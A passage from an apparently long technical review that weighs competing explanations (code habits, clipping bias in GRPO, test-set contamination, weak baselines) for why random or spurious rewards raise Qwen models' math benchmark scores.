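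This complicates the case for code, because answers with code often didn't have the problem. Writing a program may help the model calculate, or it may only help the model finish its answer. Rewarding "python" would raise the score either way. Less repetition could also explain why incorrect labels still helped under the ban on code, since a rollout has to reach an answer before it can match a label. Shao and colleagues suggest this, but they did not vary code and repetition separately in an experiment.

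Some models have improved without a useful code habit. The general Qwen2.5 1.5B model wrote no code before training, and Shao and colleagues saw no meaningful change of strategy in such models afterwards. The 1.5B model still improved clearly with format and incorrect-label rewards. It scored only 3.0% before training, so it probably had more basic faults to correct.

Qwen2.5 7B is harder to explain with this view. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it on random rewards in *Mirage or Method?*, and its MATH-500 score rose from 40.8% to 57.5%. If random rewards strengthen the most common habit, this model should have written even more bad code and lost accuracy. The main chart by Shao and colleagues also shows a gain of at least 16 points from random rewards for this model, although their text describes only the other rewards as clearly effective on it. Both studies found the gain even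 though Wu, Wang and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets a token's probability rise further before clipping applies.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reject the code explanation and argue that the training helps Qwen recall answers it has already seen. They compared the model's MATH-500 answers before and after RLVR using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text reappears in the same order in another. The overlap was 0.601 after training on random rewards and 0.555 after training on ground-truth rewards. They take the greater overlap after random rewards as a sign of recall. But in the experiment by Shao and colleagues, 232 of the 500 answers switched between code and language, in one direction or the other, after ground-truth training, compared with 199 after training on random rewards. The code explanation would therefore also predict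 less overlap after ground-truth training.

Another of their observations fits the code explanation less well. When they gave Qwen models only the first part of a test question, some of the correct answers contained valid Python that nothing had executed. They infer that the training data may have included the test problems with detailed solutions. If so, some of the apparent habit of writing code could be memory of particular solutions that contained code. Such memory can't easily explain the base-six example, in which the model failed on the original number but succeeded on a new one.

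A random reward is as likely to follow code as prose, so neither a habit of reasoning in code nor a tendency to repeat explains why random rewards should change the model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, because code use rose under random rewards when clipping was active and did not rise consistently when they prevented it.

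## The view that the training algorithm favours likely answers

Clipping can make random rewards shift a model in a consistent direction because it blocks updates that would move a token's probability past the limits but not those that would move it back. Yu and colleagues (2025), who developed DAPO, had already argued that with correct rewards, clipping makes a model explore less and rely more on what it already does. Shao and colleagues applied the argument to random rewards.

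### How a zero average becomes a push

In the main random-reward run, each training step had eight updates, and each update used the rollouts for a different set of eight questions. By the fifth update, the first four had changed the weights, making some tokens in the rollouts not yet used more likely and others less likely. The advantages of these tokens came from separate coin tosses, so they were unrelated to the changes in probability.

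Suppose a token had a probability of 0.02 when the model sampled it, and its advantage is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With a ratio limit of 0.2, clipping has no effect while the token's probability stays between 0.016 and 0.024.

| Probability at the time of the update | Ratio | Push if advantage is +1 | Push if advantage is −1 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 0.7 | up | none (clipped) | up, at half strength |
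| 0.022 | 1.1 | up | down | none |
| 0.026 | 1.3 | none (clipped) | down | down, at half strength |

Inside the clipping limits, the updates from positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Clipping removes one of the two outside those limits, so the average update is no longer zero even though the advantage still averages zero. The algorithm in effect multiplies the advantage by 1 or 0, depending on its sign.

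Shao and colleagues derive the general form. Let μ be the chance of a positive advantage multiplied by the average size of a positive advantage, which is 0.5 in the example. Because advantages average zero, the negative side has the same total, −μ. The expected gradient for a token with ratio ρ is then

$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if } \rho<1-\varepsilon\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\[2pt] -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if } \rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

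where ∇ρ is the change in the weights that raises the token's probability fastest. Without clipping, the expected gradient would be zero in all three cases.

### Why likely tokens should gain

The formula alone describes a pull back towards the probability that each token had when the model sampled it, not a preference for likely tokens. That preference comes from the limits, which are proportional to the token's probability at sampling.

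A token that starts at 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the token never reaches this limit or receives the net downward push. The same is true of every token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If the 0.85 token falls below its lower limit of 0.68, it receives a net upward push. On average, then, clipping can only raise its probability. The token at 0.02 receives a net downward push as soon as it passes 0.024, a rise of less than half a percentage point. Shao and colleagues argue that it is therefore hard for unlikely tokens to gain probability, and that over many steps the model concentrates on what it was already likely to write.

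This last step is weaker than the derivation before it. Clipping also pushes the unlikely token up if its probability falls below 0.016, and it pushes the likely one up only after a large fall. The asymmetry is easier to judge from the scores that a model computes for each token and then converts into probabilities. If the other scores stay fixed, the token at 0.02 reaches its upper limit when its score rises by 0.19 and its lower limit when its score falls by 0.23. The upper limit is slightly closer, so random drift should trigger the downward push a little more often. The token at 0.85 reaches its only attainable limit when its score falls by 0.98. The argument therefore gives a plausible direction for the bias but little indication of its size.

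Shao and colleagues looked for the effect by tracking the average probability that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to the tokens in its own rollouts. This average rose during random-reward training with clipping, as did the share of answers containing code. The average stayed roughly constant without clipping.

If clipping makes every model favour its most likely behaviour, it should raise accuracy only where that behaviour works well, as writing code does for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The general Qwen2.5 7B model does not fit this prediction well, since it uses code badly but still improved.

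### Training without clipping

Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by preventing clipping in three ways:

- They deleted the clipping rule from the objective and kept the eight updates per set of rollouts.
- They used all 1,024 rollouts in a single update, which leaves clipping nothing to act on.
- They sampled rollouts for only eight questions at a time, or 128 rollouts, and again made a single update.

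In a first comparison, none of the three alternatives reproduced the usual gain or the rise in code use in 650 steps. Shao and colleagues then repeated each version with several seeds for 200 steps and still found no meaningful improvement on average. The two versions with a single update per set stayed within a steady range, but results varied enormously when clipping was simply deleted, and some of those runs reached high accuracy.

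The two steadier versions are weaker evidence than they seem, because they made one update per step while the standard run made eight. Their 200-step runs therefore had as many updates as 25 standard steps, and their 650-step runs had as many as about 81. Random rewards raised accuracy slowly in the main experiment, so these runs may have stopped too early to show a gain. Using 1,024 rollouts per update also averages out much of the randomness.

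Removing the clipping rule is the fairest comparison because it keeps the number of updates the same. The erratic results suggest that clipping makes the gains more dependable, but they also show that a model can improve without it. Shao and colleagues suspect that groups of 16 rollouts produce very noisy updates, which can reinforce a useful behaviour by accident when there is no clipping.

### Replacing the algorithm

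Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, in *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), tested the algorithm's role by training with random rewards under four algorithms. RLOO and REBEL are designed to follow the true policy gradient or a closely related one. PPO and GRPO use shortcuts, such as clipping, that can make their updates deviate from it.

RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out") compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts for the same question. For k rollouts, its update is

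$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\left(r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\right)$$

where x is the question. If four of eight coin tosses come up heads, a rewarded rollout gets 1 − 3/7, or about +0.57, and an unrewarded one gets −0.57. The algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation and doesn't clip. A rollout's reward and the average of the others have the same expected value under random rewards, so the expected update is zero.

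REBEL treats reinforcement learning as a regression problem. It takes two answers to the same question and adjusts the model so that the change in their relative probability matches the difference in their rewards. When coin flips determine the rewards, this difference averages zero for every pair of answers, so with enough data the best fit leaves the model unchanged.

Oertell and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with several reinforcement learning algorithms. With RLOO and REBEL, the model improved when rewards were correct, and its performance stayed flat when they were random. PPO and GRPO changed its performance considerably even with random rewards, but the direction of the change varied. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

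Clipping is more likely than division by the standard deviation to explain why GRPO favours likely answers. The division changes the size of the advantages, but they still average zero under random rewards. Removing only the clipping rule from GRPO is a more precise test than changing the whole algorithm, because the four methods also differ in other ways.

Oertell and colleagues also tested the algorithms without a language model, using a two-armed bandit, a toy problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses between two options and receives a reward. Both options had the same average reward. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, developed no preference, while GRPO drifted towards whichever option it had been more likely to choose at the start.

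The bandit experiment is good evidence for the direction of the bias, since a bandit has no mathematical knowledge to bring out and no test questions to remember. It can't show how strong the bias is in a language model, where one update affects thousands of token choices at once. The language-model runs fit the clipping explanation less well than the bandit results do. If clipping steadily strengthened a habit that helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO should usually have raised its score. The score fell with one seed, which suggests that either the bias was weak in those runs or random variation overwhelmed it.

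### One token in a thousand

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues challenged the clipping explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards several times with clipping and several times without, using the same training questions, group size, ratio limit and learning rate as Shao and colleagues. Unclipped runs often improved, while clipped runs could get worse. They also found that clipping was active on about 0.1% of tokens on average and never on more than 0.2%. They put the usual rate in GRPO training below 1%.

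Chen and colleagues then estimated how much such rare clipping could matter in a rollout of 4,096 tokens. The raw term is the rollout's contribution to the objective without clipping, which is the sum over its tokens of ratio times advantage. The clipping term is the amount by which the upper limit changes that sum. They calculated that the average absolute size of the raw term is at least 17 times that of the clipping term.

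The calculation gives a minimum for the raw term and a maximum for the clipping term:

1. Most ratios are close to 1, and the average absolute advantage in a group of 16 is about 0.97. With a small allowance for ratios that differ from 1, the raw term averages at least 3,800 or so.
2. A token contributes to the clipping term only if its ratio exceeds 1.2, and then only by the excess. In their simplified model of an update, no ratio can exceed about 1.65, so the excess is at most 0.45.
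3. No advantage in a group of 16 can be larger than 3.75. With clipping active on 0.1% of tokens, and with generous allowance for clipped tokens occurring together in the same rollouts, the clipping term averages at most about 220.

The maximum ratio of 1.65 depends on the assumption that no token's probability ever falls below one in a million. If the minimum were one in ten million, the same formula would allow ratios of up to 148, and the bound would be too loose to be useful. Chen and colleagues also treat the optimiser's learning rate as the step size of a simplified update in which each context's probabilities can change separately, but in a real network all contexts share the same weights.

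Comparing values of the objective is also misleading because training follows the objective's gradient. If a token has a ratio of 1.3, clipping changes its value by only 0.1 times the advantage, but it removes the token's entire contribution to the gradient. A more direct measure of the effect is the share of tokens that lose this contribution, which is about one in a thousand.

### Whether a small bias can add up

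Even a correct bound on average absolute size would not show that the bias is unimportant. The raw term points in a random direction and averages zero, so a small bias that keeps the same direction can eventually outweigh it. Similarly, a bet on red at a single-zero roulette wheel wins or loses the whole stake, but the average loss is only 1/37 of the stake. After about 1,400 equal bets (37 squared), the expected total loss is about as large as the typical swing due to luck.

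A consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, while random contributions grow only with its square root. A bias 1/17 the size of the random part would catch up after 17², or 289, rollouts, which is less than a third of one training step. A bias 1/1,000 the size would need a million rollouts, and a run of 300 steps has only about 307,000. The bound is therefore compatible with both a bias that dominates almost at once and one that never catches up during training.

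Other considerations could move the estimate either way. Clipped tokens are probably less likely than average, and less likely tokens have more influence on the weights because the push on a token's own score is proportional to one minus its probability. The push is about six and a half times as strong for a token with probability 0.02 as for one with probability 0.85. Much of the random movement is also unrelated to useful habits such as writing code. But some clipped tokens get an upward push and others a downward one, so part of the bias cancels out. Neither group measured how consistently the bias points in one direction.

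In Chen and colleagues' runs, the policy entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, so clipping can have a cumulative effect even when it affects only 0.1% of tokens. The fall in entropy is consistent with the rise in token probability that Shao and colleagues saw. Both groups agree that clipping concentrates the model on answers it already favours, but they disagree about whether this is why accuracy rises.

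Chen and colleagues tested this by tightening the ratio limit from 0.2 to 0.15 and then 0.1, with six runs at each setting. A tighter limit should strengthen any clipping bias. At 0.1, for example, the downward push on the token with probability 0.02 would begin at 0.022 instead of 0.024. Some of these runs still failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% on MATH-500 at every limit. Tighter clipping tended to make the improving runs more alike, so it seems to have affected the path of training more than the final score.

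They also tried random rewards without clipping on a Llama 8B model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, its gradients became extremely large and its accuracy collapsed, which is the kind of failure clipping was designed to prevent. The 11-point gain before the collapse is further evidence that clipping isn't necessary for improvement, although it comes from one example.

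### Gains on average or only in some runs

The three studies' findings conflict even for ordinary clipped GRPO on the same model, though some of their settings differ. The table's values for Oertell and colleagues' study come from Chen and colleagues.

| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
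| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Random rewards with clipping | consistent gains | up with one seed, down with another | gains in some runs, declines in others |
| Random rewards without clipping | no gain on average, but some high scores | flat, with RLOO and REBEL | gains in many runs |

Oertell and colleagues also limited rollouts to 1,024 tokens, a quarter of the model's 4,096-token context window, so long solutions might have been cut off before they reached an answer. Their learning rate was five times smaller, so each update should have changed the model less, and their smaller batches made the updates noisier. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues think the results of the three studies can't be compared directly.

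The disagreement between Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues is harder to explain, since their main settings match. Chen and colleagues used a different training framework, verl, with its default prompt, which tells the model to put its final answer in a box. They believe Shao and colleagues left this instruction out, but the default Qwen prompt in Shao and colleagues' appendix includes it. The wording or position of the prompt may still have mattered, given how much this model's score varies between prompts. The frequency of clipping may also have differed. Chen and colleagues measured a rate of 0.1%, but Shao and colleagues give no rate in the June 2025 version of their paper.

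Six runs are also too few to show that clipping makes an improvement somewhat more likely, although they are enough to reveal a large and reliable effect. If each run were equally likely to improve or decline, at least five of the six would improve about 11% of the time. Shao and colleagues have the strongest evidence for an average gain, because their clipped runs improved across several seeds and four reward probabilities. The declines in the other two studies show that clipped runs do not improve as reliably in every set-up.

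Chance might produce gains in most runs even without a bias. Qwen2.5-Math-7B uses code in 65% of its answers before training, and random updates could move that share up or down. Because the share starts above one half, it is more likely to end up near 100% than near zero. It would then tend to stay there, because if all 16 rollouts for a question use code, their advantages add up to zero and nothing pushes the model back towards prose. This is consistent with the runs that used different reward probabilities, in which accuracy wandered before it settled at a high level. This explanation fits the unclipped runs of Chen and colleagues less well, because the model's outputs became more varied in those runs.

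Clipping also does not explain why random rewards helped much more on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. It acts during training and does not depend on when a test appeared. If clipping improved the model only by making it use code more often, it should also help on new questions that suit code equally well.

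## The view that the model recalls leaked test questions

If Qwen's training data included the old exams and random rewards made the model recall them more often, that would explain the gap between old and new exams. Researchers call the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data *contamination*.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed in July 2025 that Qwen2.5 recalls leaked test questions, in a paper later published at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference. They point out that Alibaba trained the model on huge amounts of web text, which could include GitHub repositories that store benchmark problems with their official solutions. They also consider a rival explanation, that Qwen is so good at mathematics that even noisy updates help it. If so, they argue, random rewards should also help on problems that can't have leaked.

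### Completing a question from its beginning

In their partial-prompt test, Wu, Zhang and colleagues give the model the first 60% of each test question and ask it to continue the text. They use no chat template (the standard text that marks where the user's message and the model's reply begin), and the model always outputs its most probable next token. They count how often the model reproduces the missing 40% exactly, and how often its continuation contains the correct answer to the full question.

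One MATH-500 question asks how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n can be any divisor of 24 other than 1. The general Qwen2.5 7B model was given the opening words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and wrote the rest of the question word for word, followed by a solution and the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors and answered that.

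The table gives the share of questions that each model completed exactly from the first 60%.

| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

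A model can guess the endings of some questions because they are short or formulaic. When Llama 3.1 8B saw 80% of each question, it completed 17.8% of MATH-500 and three of the 30 questions on AIME 2025, which it can't have seen in training. But guessing can't explain the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it saw 60% of each question. It completed none of the new questions, and a model that was just good at predicting how mathematics questions end should have completed at least a few.

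Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to truncated questions also suggest that it recalls leaked test questions. It solved 72.2% of MATH-500 when given the full questions and 53.6% when given only the first 60% of each, which is about three quarters of its full-question accuracy. On AIME 2024, it solved four of the 30 questions whether it was given all of each question or only the first 40%. On LiveMathBench, it solved only 2% when given the first 60% of each question.

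Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 2.4% of MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60% of each, but it is a poor comparison because it solved only 1.6% when given the full questions in the same set-up. The instruction-tuned version is a better comparison because it scored 43.6% with the full questions. With the first 60%, it scored 15.0%, about a third of that. Some truncated questions must therefore be answerable by inference or luck, unless a few of them were also in Llama's training data.

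A high completion rate is strong evidence of contamination, but a low rate does little to rule it out. The pre-trained version of Qwen3 14B, a later Alibaba model, completed 43.6% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each question. The version that Alibaba had trained further to answer users completed only 7.4%. The further training taught the model to respond to text instead of continuing it, so this test misses many questions that the model probably still remembers.

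### Arithmetic problems that cannot have leaked

To test random rewards without contamination, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems. They call the resulting dataset RandomCalculation. The program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It then joins these at random by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, building longer expressions out of shorter ones. There are 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 operations. One of the five-step problems is

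$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2$$

The division inside the brackets gives 5, so the brackets equal 5 − 42,875 = −42,870. Dividing 94/6 by −42,870 gives about −0.000365, and subtracting that from 45² + 81² gives the answer, 8586.000365….

A checker that accepted only exact matches would almost never reward an answer like this, and the model would have nothing to learn from. Wu, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a graded reward. For an answer a and a correct value b, it is

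$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big) - 0.5\,\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where ε is one millionth and prevents division by zero. Half of the reward depends on the absolute error and half on the error relative to the size of the answer. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, so ignoring the awkward division costs almost nothing. An answer of 8587 earns 0.50, 8000 earns 0.47, and 0 earns nothing.

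They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on the other 300, in separate runs for five-step and ten-step problems. The results depended on the reward:

- **Correct.** With the graded reward, the score rose steadily. It passed the best that the untrained model had managed in 16 attempts at each problem.
- **Random.** Training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. The AAAI version of the paper plots two such runs.
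- **Incorrect labels.** The score stayed about the same or rose slightly and unsteadily. As with random rewards, any small gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the model learning the answer format.
- **Inverted.** With 1 minus the correct reward, performance collapsed quickly.

The collapse under inverted rewards has little bearing on contamination, because rewarding wrong answers should do damage whether or not the problems have leaked. The failure of random rewards is more informative, since it counts against the idea that a model strong in mathematics will improve at any mathematical task under random updates. Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination must have caused the gains on MATH-500.

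That conclusion goes too far, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in more than its novelty. On a competition problem, the model can write a program, do algebra or reason in prose, and some of these work better than others. A long sum offers few such choices, and writing a program doesn't help much because the model would still have to invent the decimals. The code explanation therefore also predicts little or no gain. The training questions were also different, and two runs with random rewards are few when results vary so much between runs.

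Wu, Zhang and colleagues use the clipping argument to explain how random rewards could strengthen recall. In 100 MATH-500 problems, they found that the model gave high probabilities to the digits of its final answers both before and after random-reward training. On average, clipping can only raise the probabilities of such tokens. In ten-step RandomCalculation problems, by contrast, a typical digit had a probability of about 0.5. At that level, the two clipping limits are equally far away when measured in the model's underlying scores, so the upward and downward pushes should roughly cancel.

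A digit can be probable without the model having memorised it. Once the model has written √(9 × 13), 3√13 is nearly certain to follow. The digits of a long decimal are uncertain for any model that has to calculate them without writing out the steps.

The same problem affects their comparison of answers before and after training. The ROUGE-L overlap was 0.19 to 0.28 on RandomCalculation and about 0.6 on MATH-500, and they took the difference as evidence of memorization. But less predictable digits would also produce less overlap on RandomCalculation, even if the model remembered nothing from MATH-500.

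### Looking for memorised answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for recall in the model's internal workings. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. The model has 28 successive layers. Each has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), where many researchers think models store facts.

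Their main method was path patching. They gave the original and trained models the same question, copied the activity of one part of a layer from the trained model into the original, and checked whether the original then answered correctly. Copying MLP activity restored many more correct answers than copying attention activity. The effect was strong from the early layers up to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Patching had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B.

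Yan and colleagues also compared layers by replacing parts of each layer's MLP weights with average or random values and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. For two of the three sets of weights in each MLP, the change was greatest around layers 21 and 22. In Llama, by contrast, the change kept growing up to the last layer. They infer that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a memorised answer, and that layers from 21 onwards adapt the model's internal representation to it.

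A third method, the logit lens, converts the model's state after each layer into probabilities for the next token. The analysis compared two sampled solutions to one MATH-500 question whose answer is 4. In the successful one, an early signal appeared at layer 19, and the MLP at layer 23 then strongly favoured "4". In the other, the signal at layer 19 was weaker and the model wrote "3", although the later MLPs still favoured "4".

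Patching also worked well at the early layers, so it does not single out layers 18 to 20. Yan and colleagues chose those layers because they come just before the drop and other measurements change there. Qwen3 8B, which shows signs of contamination in the partial-prompt test, did not have the same patching pattern, although its logit-lens results were similar.

If the trained model is recalling leaked answers, interfering with these layers should do more harm on MATH-500 than on LiveMathBench.

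| Method | MATH-500 | LiveMathBench | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking how improbable the model finds the correct answer during training | falls | stays high | correlational |
| Restoring the original MLP weights in layers 18–20 | 98% → 86% on questions labelled as leaked | stays at 70% | causal |
| Weakening or strengthening ten neurons in layer 18 | −3.8 or +4.4 points (MinervaMath included) | no clear pattern | causal |
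| Weakening 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a detector reports recall | 100% → 85.2% on 128 newly correct questions | 21% → 21%; detector never triggered | causal |

The last three rows give causal evidence in the sense that Yan and colleagues changed the model and its accuracy changed. The logit-lens readings are correlational evidence, like the first row. Path patching is also causal, but it shows only that the copied activity can produce the correct answer. None of these methods alone shows that the answer came from memory.

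The evidence for recall depends on correctly identifying which questions leaked. Yan and colleagues labelled a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and as stable if the model got it right both times. A question that the model had learned to solve by better reasoning would therefore count as leaked. Stable questions are also likely to be easier, which could be why restoring the original weights hardly affected the model's performance on them.

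The labels are also inconsistent with the weight experiment. By definition, the original model should score zero on the leaked questions, but in that experiment it scored 78% on the MATH-500 set. Different prompts or sampling settings may explain the discrepancy, but the original model could already solve most of these questions under some conditions. Restoring its weights in layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added.

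The choice of neurons in layer 18 is also questionable, because Yan and colleagues picked them partly for promoting the tokens of the correct answer. Strengthening such neurons could raise accuracy even if the model had worked the answer out rather than recalled it.

The detector experiment is the most careful of the four because it barely affects other questions. The detector triggered on 79 of the 128 newly correct MATH-500 questions, never on AIME 2025, and on three of 200 questions from two other recent benchmarks. Weakening the neurons made 19 of the 128 newly correct answers (15%) wrong. Yan and colleagues think other layers also take part in recall, so the share that depends on recall could be higher, but the experiment can't show by how much.

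LiveMathBench is a weak control in some of these comparisons. The trained model solved only 21 of its 100 questions in the detector experiment, so the weight experiment can only have had a few questions to use. The model's score on LiveMathBench did improve slightly under spurious rewards, and largely the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this improvement to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, so they accept that spurious rewards can help a little without the model recalling leaked questions.

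Their results also apply less directly to random rewards than the paper's title suggests. They used models trained on incorrect labels, rather than with random rewards, to track the probability of correct answers and to make comparisons with other model families.

### Gains on questions that did not leak

The best evidence against contamination as a complete explanation comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues, who looked for gains outside mathematics. They used KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend as little as possible on prior knowledge. Each question in its Operation category defines an unfamiliar mathematical operation and requires the model to apply it. They ran the partial-prompt test on this category with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and neither model completed any question exactly, even when given the first 80% of it.

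Both model families nevertheless improved with random rewards. Qwen2.5 7B's score on the Operation questions rose from 27.2% to 53.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's rose from 60.4% to 69.2%. With correct rewards, the scores rose to 82.4% and 76.0%, so random rewards produced about half the gain of correct rewards for each model. The training questions were logic puzzles from a different collection.

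Learning to format answers correctly could explain part of these gains. A reward for format alone raised the Qwen model's score by 10.0 points and the Llama model's by 8.4, which is nearly all of Llama's gain from random rewards. But recall of the test questions is not a plausible explanation for either model. Wu, Wang and colleagues report one score for each combination of model and reward, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

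Random rewards helped on some uncontaminated tasks but failed on many others. Both models got slightly worse on the logic and cipher categories of KOR-Bench, and neither changed by more than about a point on puzzles. The failure of random rewards on RandomCalculation is therefore unsurprising, even without contamination as an explanation.

MinervaMath also poses a problem for the contamination view. Yan and colleagues, who support that view, treat MinervaMath as contaminated because it and MATH-500 had the largest gains from spurious rewards. They also report that, after training, the model was better at completing the questions it newly answered correctly. But in the partial-prompt test by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of MinervaMath's 272 questions from the first 60%, and it answered 2.9% correctly. If MinervaMath did not leak, spurious rewards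 produced some of their largest gains on a clean test. The layers Yan and colleagues identified would also have to do something other than recall test answers, because restoring them lowered accuracy on MinervaMath too, from 88% to 72%.

OLMo 2 also reportedly improved on synthetic arithmetic, and Chen and colleagues found gains for a distilled Llama model and QwQ-32B, a larger Alibaba model.

### How much leakage can explain

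MATH-500 almost certainly leaked into the training data of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A model can't reproduce the exact endings of 273 questions by skill alone, and its failure on new questions rules out most other explanations. The evidence for AMC is nearly as strong. For AIME 2024, the model completed only six questions, but it answered as many questions from the first 40% of the text as from the whole text, which is hard to explain without a leak. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that contamination casts doubt on every result obtained with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 or AIME 2024, including gains from correct rewards as well as random ones.

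It is plausible but unproven that leakage explains the *size* of the gain on these tests. The model could complete 273 of the MATH-500 questions, which is more than enough leaked material to account for the 107 correct answers that random rewards added. Training could also make recall easier without teaching the model anything. With the chat template, the untrained model answered 20.2% of MATH-500 from the first 60% of each question, compared with 53.6% without the template. The template seems to keep the model from using what it remembers, and training with the template could remove that obstacle.

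However, the template also lowered the untrained model's score on full MinervaMath questions, from 14.7% to 9.2%, so it interferes with more than recall. The difference in gains between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 fits leakage but does not prove it. A more direct test would divide MATH-500 into questions the base model can complete and questions it can't, then compare the gains from random rewards. If leakage explains most of the gain, the first group should account for most of it, even after matching the two groups for difficulty. Until someone does this with several training runs, the share of the 21.4 points that comes from recall is unknown.

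Leakage does not explain all the gains from random rewards. The KOR-Bench results show this for both Qwen and Llama, and the small improvement on LiveMathBench shows it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. On an old test, contamination can make a useless reward look much better than it is, but random rewards can also raise scores on questions the model has never seen.

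## The view that the gains come from weak baselines and answer format

With random rewards, the model's score rose 21.4 points, from 49.4% before training to 70.8% after it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu dispute the starting score. In a blog post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), they compared the starting scores in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with other measurements of the same untrained models. The seven include the *Spurious Rewards* paper, the one-example paper by Wang and colleagues, and three papers that reward a model for being confident. In most of them, the untrained model scored far below its results in Alibaba's reports or in independent tests. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in those other measurements.

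Chandak and colleagues do not deny that the scores rose. They argue that a researcher could have raised them without changing any weights, by using a suitable prompt, the recommended sampling settings, a better program for reading the answers, or a few worked examples in the prompt. (Some of Alibaba's scores come from prompts with worked examples, and they concede that comparing these with a trained model that saw no examples is not entirely fair.)

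### The gains from other starting points

Chandak and colleagues take their baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), a study of evaluation practice that measured the untrained model at 64.3% on MATH-500, averaged over three runs. A reader of the blog post objected that 49.4% is believable because Alibaba's own paper gives only 55.4%. Chandak and colleagues replied that Alibaba's figure is for the full MATH test, and that two other papers put the untrained model at 63.6% and 64.8% on MATH-500.

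The baseline is even higher with the "lorem ipsum" placeholder prompt (68.8%) and in the tests that Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran without the chat template (72.2%). The table shows the gains recomputed from each baseline, using the final scores that Shao and colleagues reported.

| Reward | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% (as reported) | Gain from 64.3% (Hochlehnert and colleagues) | Gain from 68.8% (placeholder prompt) | Gain from 72.2% (no chat template) |
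|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 | +9.7 | +6.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 | +7.7 | +4.3 |
| One example | 75.4% | +26.0 | +11.1 | +6.6 | +3.2 |
| Incorrect labels | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 | +4.7 | +1.3 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 | +2.0 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 | −5.6 | −9.0 |

Random rewards produce 74% of the gain from ground-truth rewards, but this share also depends on the baseline. It falls to 46% with the baseline of 64.3% and to 21% with the placeholder baseline.

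The problem affects other models too. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the general Qwen2.5 7B model at 64.6% before training, while Shao and colleagues started from 41.6%. In *Mirage or Method?*, random rewards brought this model to 57.5%, still seven points below 64.6%. One-example training keeps more of its reported gain. A summary of the seven cases by Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, gives the main one-example result as a rise from 36.0% to 73.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured that model at 51.7%, which would still leave a gain of about 22 points.

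### How both baselines can be right

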